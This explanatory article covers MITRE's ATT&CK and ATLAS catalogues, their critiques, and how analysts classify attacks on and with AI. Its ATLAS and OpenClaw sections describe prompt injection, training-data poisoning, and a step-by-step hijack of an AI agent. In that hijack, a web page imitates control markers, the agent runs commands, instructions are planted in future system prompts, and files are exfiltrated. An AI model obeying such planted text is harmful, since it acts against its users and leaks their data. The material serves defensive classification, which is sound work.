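# MITRE ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS: classifying attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI

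## How ATT&amp;CK catalogues the behavior of hackers

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what hackers do when they break into computer networks, and especially what they do once inside. MITRE, a nonprofit American research organization, began it in 2013, released it in 2015 and now revises it twice a year. The name is short for "Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge". Companies and government agencies use its numbered entries to describe attacks and check their own defenses. MITRE later reused the design for ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Analysts now use both for incidents that involve AI, including some in which no hacker took part.

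### A spreadsheet from Fort Meade

ATT&CK grew out of the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), a research program that MITRE set up in 2010. The researchers assumed that a determined intruder would eventually get in, and they wanted to know how to detect one who already had. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) cites a security firm's estimate that organizations breached in 2015 took a median of 146 days to find out. For FMX, MITRE put sensors on about 250 computers that its employees used for everyday work. A "red team" then attacked these machines, a "blue team" looked for traces of the attacks, and a "white team" planned and supervised the exercise.

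During a 2013 exercise, the white team noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers and asked for a change, but nobody had the vocabulary to describe it. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, says in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* that the white team fell back on recordings of real attacks, taken from decoy machines, and that the exercise ended with an Excel spreadsheet listing intrusion techniques in common terms. In a slightly different version in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense*, Pennington says that the red and blue teams lacked a shared vocabulary and that Pennington's officemate, Blake Strom, spotted the problem.

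The public release of May 2015 covered only Windows, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to Pennington, hardly anyone responded at first. The catalogue has since expanded to cover Linux, macOS, cloud services, phones and industrial control systems. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks alone, and profiles of 178 hacking groups.

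### One intrusion, step by step

ATT&CK uses four terms to describe how hackers behave. A *tactic* is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as obtaining login credentials. A *technique* is a way of reaching that goal, such as "OS Credential Dumping", which means copying credentials out of the operating system. A *sub-technique* is a more specific version of a technique, such as reading credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A *procedure* is what a particular attacker did in a documented case. For example, the group APT28 used PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory. One procedure can involve several techniques, and this one involves three. MITRE arranges the tactics and techniques in a matrix, with a column for each tactic and its techniques as cells beneath it.

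In the 2017 report, Strom and colleagues put together a hypothetical intrusion from methods that real groups had used. The victim gets an email about some current event, with a .zip file attached. Inside is a malicious program disguised as a PDF, and opening it gives a distant operator control of the computer. The operator looks around with ordinary Windows tools, collects credentials, moves to other machines, gathers documents in one place, compresses and encrypts them, and sends them out. The report attaches 28 ATT&CK labels to this short story. Five of the steps look like this with current ID numbers:

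| What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique or sub-technique |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the disguised program | Initial Access | Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
| Runs scripts on the victim's computer | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter: PowerShell (T1059.001) |
| Copies credentials from memory with a tool called Mimikatz | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping: LSASS Memory (T1003.001) |
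| Uses them to reach other machines through Windows file shares | Lateral Movement | Remote Services: SMB/Windows Admin Shares (T1021.002) |
| Sends the documents out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) |

The last label applies only if the files leave through the same channel that carries the operator's commands, called the command-and-control (C2) channel. The 2017 report instead labels that step by the web protocol and encryption the attacker used, and both readings are defensible.

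The tactics in ATT&CK have no set order, and a single intrusion may not include all of them, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is the main difference from the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defense company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into successive phases. The hypothetical operator would go back to looking around and collecting credentials on every new machine, while an attacker who only wants to wipe disks has no need to exfiltrate anything. A single technique can also belong to several tactics. For example, a scheduled task can run a program on another machine or bring malware back after every restart. ATT&CK gives analysts a shared vocabulary for describing these behaviors. Without one, according to Portland State University's course page *Adversary Models*, one analyst's "lateral movement" is another's "network pivot", and findings from two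 cases are impossible to compare.

### What earns an entry

ATT&CK mostly lists techniques that attackers have been caught using, in order to keep out attacks that work in theory but that nobody uses. The catalogue's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), traces most of the content to public reports on "advanced persistent threats", the field's name for skilled groups that get into a network and stay there. When MITRE records that a group used a technique, it cites an open source that readers can check, and it does not accept leaked or classified material.

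The rule does not require public evidence that attackers have used a behavior, though. Strom and colleagues distinguish four states of the evidence. A behavior is "reported" if there are public accounts of its use, and "reported, non-public" if the technique is publicly known but the accounts of its use are private. It is "underreported" if it is probably in use but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to circulate. An "unreported" behavior has no known use, but MITRE may still add it if professional testers have published the method and the staff think attackers are likely to adopt it. An entry therefore does not prove that anyone has carried out the attack. Readers can look for that evidence in the procedure examples on the entry's page.

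To get its own entry, a behavior with evidence of use must also differ from existing entries in its purpose, how attackers carry it out, and how defenders would detect or prevent it. Process injection, which means running malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running, passed that test. SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into a badly secured web form, is much better known but has no entry of its own. It is one more way to exploit a software flaw, and defenders handle its many variants in much the same way. The design paper calls the process "as much of an art as it is a science".

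All of these entries describe behavior, which was a deliberate break with common practice. Many defensive tools looked, and still look, for *indicators*, such as the hash of a known malicious file (a fingerprint computed from its contents) or an IP address or domain name that attackers have used. Attackers can replace these with almost no effort. The operator in the 2017 example drops each domain after a few days and tests the malware against antivirus products before sending it. But the operator cannot easily avoid interacting with Windows in the ways Windows allows. Malware that has to survive a restart needs some mechanism for it, such as a new system service, and the creation of that service is visible whatever the file's hash is. The security researcher David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" illustrates the same idea, that kinds of evidence differ in how hard it is for an attacker to evade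 a detection that relies on them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center at MITRE, has built on his work.

Behavior is harder to use as evidence of an attack than a file hash. A hash on a blocklist identifies a file that someone has already judged malicious, but creating a scheduled task, which attackers do, is also routine work for system administrators. Most of the behavior ATT&CK catalogues is legitimate when authorized users do it, so a defender who raised an alarm at every instance would have too many alarms to investigate.

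### Threat-informed defense

MITRE calls the practice built on the catalogue *threat-informed defense*, which means choosing and testing defenses according to what known attackers do. Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, describes it as reading the adversary's playbook and organizing the defense around it.

Cataloguing usually starts with a report on a particular group. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into American critical infrastructure. CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* includes tables that match the group's actions to ATT&CK techniques, and MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* entry has a similar list. For example, the group saved a copy of the database that holds an organization's Windows accounts to a temporary folder, which is classified as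 Local Data Staging (T1074.001). It also targeted credentials that network administrators had stored in their browsers (T1555.003). A water company worried about Volt Typhoon can use such a list to check which of the group's actions it would notice. The techniques alone are not enough to identify an intruder as Volt Typhoon, because many groups use the same ones.

A gap assessment goes down the list and checks which behaviors an organization can detect. Teams often record the results by coloring in the matrix. Strom and colleagues did this in 2017 for an imaginary company with sensors only at the edge of its network, and argued that it would struggle to detect many of the behaviors with any confidence. Governments use the matrix in a similar way. For example, Western Australia's security operations center has published a *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*.

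The remaining part is to imitate the attackers and see what happens. MITRE ran six such games in 2012 and 2013. The blue team usually started weeks after the attack, knowing only that something had happened within a period of about a month. It did well in the first game, against a red team that was deliberately easy to notice. In the second, the red team renamed the built-in Windows commands it was using, and many of the detection rules written after the first game found nothing. One of those rules watched for suspicious commands associated with more than 20 techniques. The blue team had already changed it to look for groups of commands, because single commands set it off too often. Now the team had to search for the arguments that people typically type after those commands, which produced more false alarms but did reveal the red team.

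The approach has become popular. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey by an industry analyst in which more than 80% of North American organizations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. The survey measures how much organizations rely on ATT&CK, but it is little evidence of whether they get hacked less.

### What a colored cell means

The second game illustrates the most common complaint about ATT&CK, that a colored matrix can overstate how well defenders detect attacks. The suspicious-commands rule would have filled in more than 20 cells of the matrix on the same day that a few renamed files defeated it.

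Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks what "covered" means when a security team marks techniques green. A detection rule may carry a technique's tag and still miss most of the ways to perform the technique. In the design paper's example, an attacker can read a computer's network settings by running ipconfig.exe, and a defender can log every run of it, but a PowerShell command returns the same details without using that program. The security company SpecterOps compares two public rules for one behavior in *Part 13* (2024) and finds that a rule can depend on the details of a single tool when it should detect what the tool does.

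MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs from Sigma, a public collection. The center's *Blog Posts* report that the rules' ATT&CK tags did not reveal how deep or how good the detection was. A follow-up using Volt Typhoon's known behavior found that high coverage of techniques could hide gaps in coverage of the different ways to carry them out. The rules came from one collection and covered one kind of log, so the result cannot give a general rate of failure. The finding does carry some weight because it comes from the organization with the most reason to defend ATT&CK.

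Strom and colleagues, who designed ATT&CK, call full coverage unrealistic, warn against treating the matrix as a checklist, and expect anyone who claims to cover a technique to be able to name the procedures they cover. Feffer proposes replacing the single color with separate measures of how many implementations of a technique the rules catch and how good the detection is. Both answers are reasonable, and they place the problem more in the heatmap than in the catalogue, though the catalogue's layout as a grid of equal boxes still encourages people to color it in.

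The ATT&CK matrix gives a rare technique as much space as one that appears in most intrusions, so a team could cover 200 of the 227 techniques and still miss the ones its attackers rely on. MITRE leaves the weighting to users because it depends on who is defending what. The 2017 report suggests starting with behaviors that are common among the groups one worries about, that do the most damage, that existing data can reveal, and that legitimate users seldom show. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a project called Top ATT&CK Techniques, which has a local extension in Australia, according to the center's *2025 Impact Report*. Any ranking by frequency is limited because it can count only the incidents that somebody wrote up.

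Analysts also map the same event differently. Sometimes this is harmless. For example, web traffic to an attacker's server over an unusual port belongs under two techniques, and the design paper recommends recording both. Deleted files are harder to classify because the label depends on the attacker's motive. Deleting files to cover tracks is File Deletion, a way of hiding, while deleting them to destroy the victim's data is Data Destruction, under the tactic Impact. The command may be identical in both cases, and the log will not record the motive. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published a mapping guide with MITRE and offers a tool called Decider to help analysts choose. The design paper also advises against recording a technique that the source does not clearly support. This guidance should remove careless disagreements, but others will remain because tactics are goals, which analysts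 have to infer.

ATT&CK contains only what people saw and reported, and of the objections to it, this one has the least satisfying answer. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. There are fewer reports on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows, so MITRE relaxes its criteria for them. It also takes private contributions into account, using the "underreported" category. In the interview with Help Net Security, Pennington defends the catalogue by saying that intruders are creatures of habit and still use behaviors documented a decade ago. This is a good argument for using the catalogue as a guide to familiar attacks, but a weaker one for new kinds of attack, which have to happen, be discovered and be reported before MITRE gives them a number.

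### The shrinking product tests

MITRE also publicly tests commercial security products by imitating known hacker groups. For years these tests, called the ATT&CK Evaluations, had a reputation as the gold standard of independent testing. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the enterprise round drew 30 vendors in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all announced that they were leaving the 2025 round.

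Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, responded that the team makes the test harder every year to push the industry forward. He conceded that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". Vendors have an obvious motive to drop out of a hard test, so the decline alone does not show that the test was bad. But comparing 11 products helps a buyer less than comparing 30. In September 2026 the British firm SE Labs announced a rival program, PIVOT, with CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks among the participants. Its testers follow each attack from start to finish and record whether a product stopped it or only detected it while the intruder carried on, which addresses the complaint about heatmaps. Poireault expects results in January 2027. Clancy has welcomed the vendors' investment in independent testing.

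In February 2026 MITRE also set up an Advisory Council for ATT&CK as a whole. Its twelve members include Pennington, Clancy, and people from Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and CISA. They advise on strategy, content and quality standards, but MITRE makes the decisions. The announcement does not mention the Evaluations.

### When a category splits

The catalogue's labels change, and old mappings go out of date. PowerShell was T1086 in the 2017 report and is T1059.001 today. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record a much larger change on April 28, 2026, when version 19 split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". The old tactic mixed two goals. An attacker who disguises malware as a system file wants to go unnoticed, which is now Stealth. One who switches off the antivirus software or tampers with its logs is attacking the defense itself. MITRE's *Defense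 Impairment* page describes the aim as making sure defenders "can't see or trust what's happening".

The distinction is sensible, but it made work for everyone who had used the old labels. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for customers of that company's security software, explains the resulting changes. MITRE gave Defense Impairment a new number, TA0112, but gave Stealth the number that had belonged to Defense Evasion, TA0005. It also revoked the technique Impair Defenses (T1562), merged parts of it into a new one called Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and reissued the rest under other numbers. Elastic's customers have to correct their own rules by hand, deciding whether each concerns hiding or sabotage. Even then, the alerts already in their archives keep the old label. A search for TA0005 therefore returns both Defense Evasion alerts from before the change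 and Stealth alerts from after it, and a chart of TA0005 over time may show a drop caused by the relabeling rather than by any change in attacks.

MITRE's entry for *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) dates from April 14, 2026, but its procedure examples include the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, because MITRE moved older cases under the new heading. A report from before the split and the current website can therefore give different technique numbers for the same act, and both can be right. The American agencies' advisory on Volt Typhoon avoids this confusion by stating that its mappings refer to version 14 of ATT&amp;CK.

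## ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems

ATT&CK describes intrusions into computers and networks, but some attacks on AI systems need no intrusion. When MITRE began working on such attacks, Charles Clancy said in an interview with MITRE that a self-driving car may read a stop sign as a speed limit if someone puts a sticker on it. The attacker doesn't steal a password or run code on the car. ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of such attacks and of the growing number that combine them with ordinary hacking.

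### A form that analysts already knew

ATLAS started as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 other organizations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Academics had been warning about attacks on machine learning since 2004, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), but few companies had prepared for them. Of the 28 businesses Microsoft surveyed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see the risk as futuristic.

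Many of the analysts Microsoft wanted to reach already used ATT&CK, so it chose a matrix with the same structure to spare them from learning a new framework. Microsoft had also noticed that attackers who copy a model tend to do so to fool the original later, and that attackers mix attacks on the model with familiar steps such as phishing and lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others). A matrix suits these patterns better than a list of separate flaws.

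In the matrix's introduction, MITRE (2020) also explains why the existing way of modeling hackers needed extending. These attacks exploit inherent limitations of the learning algorithms, whereas a conventional vulnerability belongs to particular software or hardware. A vendor can usually patch a faulty program, but no single patch will stop a model from making errors on unusual inputs.

Microsoft and MITRE filled the first matrix with attacks they had vetted as effective against machine-learning systems in commercial use. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine-learning research at MITRE, said in the same interview that anyone who just tries to imagine every possible vulnerability will "never get anywhere". Clancy was also wary of exaggeration, and cited a power-industry truism that the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries are squirrels. The vetting did not require that real attackers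 had used an attack, only that it worked against real systems, and MITRE has since relaxed that requirement further.

In 2021 more organizations joined, and the second version was named ATLAS, short for "Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems", as Law records in a university glossary.

### Two extra tactics and four typical attacks

ATLAS uses ATT&CK's structure of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, and puts "AML" in front of its ID numbers. Version 2026.07 of the data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen refer to a tactic in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access means getting access to a model, ranging from full knowledge of its internals to use of a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging means preparing the attack, for example by training a similar model to practice on.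 Attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

Four techniques give an idea of what ATLAS covers:

- **Poison Training Data.** The attacker slips bad examples into the data that a model will learn from, such as spam labeled as legitimate mail, and the finished model then makes the mistakes the attacker wants.
- **Evade AI Model.** The attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input. The stop sign is one example, and malware altered to look harmless to an AI-based scanner is another.
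- **Create Proxy AI Model.** This is a form of model theft. The attacker queries a private model over and over, collects its answers, and trains a copy on them. The description that MISP, an open threat-intelligence project, reproduces from ATLAS notes that the copy is useful for crafting inputs that will fool the original.
- **LLM Prompt Injection.** The attacker gets a language model to follow the attacker's instructions. MITRE distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker enters the text, from indirect injection, where the model picks it up from another source during normal use. A third variety, triggered injection, waits for a user action or system event. According to MITRE's *Indirect*, the source can be a website or database, and the text may be invisible to the user.

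ATLAS also labels techniques by the kind of system they apply to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or the enterprise around the model.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE counted 30 techniques and 15 case studies in *October 2021* (2021), and 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, puts the number of techniques at 84 in November 2025. By February 2026 the case studies had reached number AML.CS0051. MITRE numbers them from zero, so there should be 52 if it has not withdrawn any.

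The number of tactics has changed less, from 15 in September 2025 to 16 now. In 2021 MITRE imported 14 tactics from ATT&CK. By the dates in the current file, it wrote AI-specific versions of ten of them in January 2022, followed by Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. The later additions suit AI agents but make little sense for a program that only sorts images. Agents take actions through tools over many steps and, according to the Lateral Movement entry, commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

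ATLAS borrows from ATT&CK, so parts of it can become outdated when ATT&CK changes. The ATLAS file still has a tactic called Defense Evasion that refers to TA0005, but ATT&CK has used that number for Stealth since April 2026. ATLAS also has no equivalent of ATT&CK's new Defense Impairment tactic. An attack that switches off an agent's security features is therefore classed as Defense Evasion in ATLAS, although it is closer to impairment than to hiding.

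### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

In September 2025 MITRE began giving each technique a maturity label, based on the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means a red team or researcher has made it work on a realistic system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The labels are a poor guide to how difficult a technique is. For example, ATLAS lists reading a target's technical blogs as a way to learn about its AI systems. This is easy to do, but ATLAS labels it only "feasible" because MITRE has less evidence of it than of Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which is labelled "realized". That is a broad technique for collecting published software, data and model files.

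ATT&CK includes a few techniques with no known use as exceptions, while ATLAS routinely includes laboratory results and labels them as such. The ATLAS approach is looser but more open, since ATT&CK readers have to work out from the procedure examples whether a technique has been used in real attacks. As in every matrix, though, a technique shown only in a laboratory takes up as much space as a common one. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets readers sort techniques by maturity, which solves this problem for those who use it.

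The opposite complaint about ATLAS, that it lags behind new threats, has some merit. Lateral Movement, for instance, did not get its own entry until four years after MITRE imported the tactic. But MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and set up a faster process for analyzing major incidents. The project behind these changes has members including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

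The two complaints conflict. MITRE would always be late if it listed only attacks that had already harmed someone, but listing what researchers can do means that some entries will describe attacks that never happen. Much of the recent material comes from security companies. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells protection for AI agents, contributed a case study on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an outsider manipulates the assistant so that an employee who asks for a supplier's bank details gets fraudulent ones. The warning is useful, but what such companies choose to investigate partly reflects what they sell. Including attacks shown only by researchers still seems better for a young catalogue, provided that nobody treats the number of techniques as the number of threats.

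### Taking over OpenClaw

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw shows how the catalogue works in practice. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people connect to services such as WhatsApp and Slack and extend with add-ons called skills. It can act on its users' computers without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) published the investigation on February 9, six days after the last of the four attacks it covers:

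- On January 25, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, with credentials for connected services in a configuration file. Asking the agent through its chat window was enough to get full control of the container it ran in.
- On January 26, researchers showed that a skill with a malicious prompt hidden inside could run code on a user's machine. They also exploited flaws in the skill registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
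- On February 1, a researcher reported that a single click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings and take over the computer.
- On February 3, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could turn the agent into a remote-controlled tool.

The HiddenLayer attack starts with a web page containing text that imitates the markers OpenClaw uses for its own control messages. When the agent reads the page, its model treats the text as a legitimate instruction and calls a tool that runs commands. A script then adds the attacker's instructions to future system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. From then on, the attacker can send the agent new instructions from a remote server.

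MITRE's table of techniques covers all four attacks together. For this one, the closest matches are as follows, with a last row for what the attacker might do next:

| Step | Tactic | ATLAS technique | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page and obeys it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Filter what goes into and comes out of the model |
| The model calls a tool that runs commands | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Restrict tool use when the agent is working from untrusted data |
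| The script plants lasting instructions | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Protect the agent's memory, and separate the component that reads web pages from the one with high privileges |
| The agent sends out the user's files | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Require human approval |

The second row is probably the best place to break the attack chain. A filter has to recognize malicious text, and the attacker can keep rewording it, much as MITRE's red team once got past detection rules by renaming commands. A rule that the agent may not run commands because of what it reads on a web page applies however the text is worded. But it also makes the agent less useful, because people want agents that can act on what they read. The third row points to a weakness in OpenClaw's design. The agent stored web pages, user commands and skill output in memory in the same way,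 with no record of which to trust and no expiry date.

MITRE also drew the attacks as a graph to find the techniques that attackers rely on, which *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls "chokepoint techniques". Prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration came up most often. In principle, blocking one of these disrupts several attacks at once.

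MITRE had no mitigation to offer, though, for configuration changes, malicious links or escapes from the sandbox, the restricted environment that is supposed to contain the agent. It wrote "Still Under Investigation" beside all three. These techniques, which MITRE was quick to catalogue, make up most of the one-click attack. That attack exploits a software flaw listed in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities, so the natural remedy is to update the program.

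MITRE is also too confident about how likely these attacks are. It suggests using maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, and says that every technique in the report was at least "demonstrated". But researchers carried out all four attacks, so the techniques that recur in the graph are the ones that a few skilled people tried within ten days. Criminals may prefer others. The report is more convincing as a list of ways into OpenClaw. The project's developers seem to find the format useful, since OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* follows it.

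### The same attack in NIST's and OWASP's terms

Two other classifications overlap with much of ATLAS but serve different purposes. The first is from NIST, the US government's standards institute, which released a draft of its newest edition on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on agents and refers to "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier editions had "AI". NIST sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the attacker's goals as violating the system's availability, its integrity or someone's privacy.

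In NIST's taxonomy, the HiddenLayer attack is an indirect prompt injection against a deployed generative system. It violates integrity because the agent stops doing what its owner wants, and it also violates privacy if the attacker then takes files. The attacker must control a page that the agent will read and must know what OpenClaw's control markers look like, but does not need access to the model's internals. This description omits the order of events, which ATLAS records, but it makes the assumptions explicit, so an engineer can ask what else an attacker with the same access and knowledge could do. NIST intends the taxonomy as a common language for future standards.

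OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, ranks risks so that developers know where to start. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP released the third version of its Top 10 for language-model applications on August 4. Prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest, from supply chain risks in fourth place to improper output handling in tenth.

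The HiddenLayer attack belongs under the first entry, and the damage it can do belongs under the third. For prompt injection, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and what its output can reach. OWASP says its separate Top 10 for agents covers memory poisoning, privilege escalation, cascading failures and the abuse of trust between agents. The planted instructions in the HiddenLayer attack are similar to memory poisoning.

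OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than MITRE does. Its definition includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, while ATLAS requires an adversary. The OWASP list also has an entry for misinformation, which needs no attacker.

The ranking deserves some caution. The project had data on 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, but this data counted for only about 25% of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for 75%, according to Cyber Security News. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it so hard that few clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection, and the same argument could defend a high rank for almost any risk. The case for excessive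 agency looks firmer. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a sponsor of the project, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that it is the risk on which the experts and the incident record agree most clearly. However, Zenity sells products for this problem, and Coker reports a similarly close match for sensitive information disclosure.

### Prompt injection enters ATT&CK

ATLAS covered prompt injection before ATT&CK did. In October 2026, ATT&CK version 20 added what MITRE's release notes call "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for enterprise networks. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees), a study guide to version 20, marks Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) as new and places both under the Execution tactic. A Japanese trade report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also mentions an addition covering data exfiltration through AI agents.

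The overlap makes sense because an office worker's AI agent is now part of the network that ATT&CK describes. An intruder can use a malicious page that gets the agent to run commands in the same way as a malicious attachment. An analyst can record the HiddenLayer attack in ATT&CK alone, using T1698 followed by the ordinary techniques for running commands and removing data. ATLAS is still better for recording poisoned training data, evasion and copied models, because these attacks target the model and may not involve an intrusion.

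The new entries do not show how common prompt injection is. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS data, lists it as "realized", so MITRE has evidence of real use, but the label would be the same for one incident or a thousand.

The two catalogues also divide prompt injection differently. ATLAS has one technique, AML.T0051, with direct, indirect and triggered injection as sub-techniques, while ATT&CK has two separate techniques and no triggered variety. Counting incidents by technique therefore gives one total in ATLAS and two in ATT&CK, and a triggered injection recorded in ATLAS has no obvious place in ATT&CK.

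## Hackers who use AI, and how much it helps them

Some hackers use AI to attack ordinary targets, such as a company's mail server. Researchers want to know which techniques these hackers use AI for and how much more they achieve with it than without it, which is called *uplift*. ATT&CK helps only with the question about techniques. If a hacker gets a chatbot to write a phishing email, an analyst records the same entry, Phishing (T1566), whether the chatbot doubled the number of victims or saved the hacker ten minutes. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with the same attack carried out without AI, and incident reports rarely include one.

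### From "LLM-themed" labels to ATT&CK entries

Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, produced an early mapping of hackers' AI use in February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* describes how five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea used large language models (LLMs). Microsoft sorted these uses under "LLM-themed" labels, which it proposed adding to MITRE's catalogues. For example, a group tied to Russian military intelligence used LLMs to research satellite communications and radar, which Microsoft labeled "LLM-informed reconnaissance". A North Korean group used them to draft text for phishing.

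These uses were modest. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attacks, and OpenAI said that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental" help beyond what hackers could get from non-AI tools. OpenAI's assessment of uplift came from separate tests with security experts and could not have been inferred from the labels. It also describes a model that is now long out of date.

The next month, MITRE added a sub-technique to ATT&CK for hackers' use of AI, called Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007). According to Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the entry, it covers using AI to write phishing messages in various languages, research vulnerabilities and refine malicious scripts. Two more entries followed in March 2026. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes T1682, which covers hackers asking a chatbot about their targets. The group Kimsuky, for instance,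 used language models to find think tanks and experts to target with phishing emails. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) describes T1683, which covers text, audio, images and video for deceiving people but excludes malicious code. It also applies to material made by hand, so the label alone does not show that anyone used AI.

MITRE warns on both of the newer pages that targets cannot see much of this activity. AI companies can see it when it happens on their own products, so much of the evidence comes from them.

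### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a much larger mapping in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics in that version.

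| What the account used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware (T1587.001) | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or information (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Impairing defenses (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (a whole tactic) | 6.5% |

MITRE retired T1562 when it split Defense Evasion, so anyone repeating the study with today's ATT&CK would have to relabel more than half of the accounts.

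Most of these hackers used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it to move around inside a network. The median account used 16 techniques, and the number varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled and 20 for the most skilled. Using that many techniques might have pointed to a capable, well-funded group five years ago, but it may now only mean that someone asked a model a lot of questions.

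Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that hackers, including less skilled ones, are starting to use AI in live operations.

### Adding up risk

The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues instead sum three components: the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

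Suppose, as an invented example, that each component runs from 0 to 1 and all three count equally. A criminal with clear intent (0.8) gets Claude to write working malware (0.9) but has not yet used it on anyone (0). Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 1.7 out of 3, or 57 on a scale of 100. Anthropic wants to notice this person before there is a victim, so adding makes sense for its purpose. The drawback is that someone with 0.57 on every component, who may already be doing damage, also gets 57.

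Guru and colleagues accept that trade-off. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score includes the model's contribution, but it does not measure uplift because nobody observed the same hackers working without Claude.

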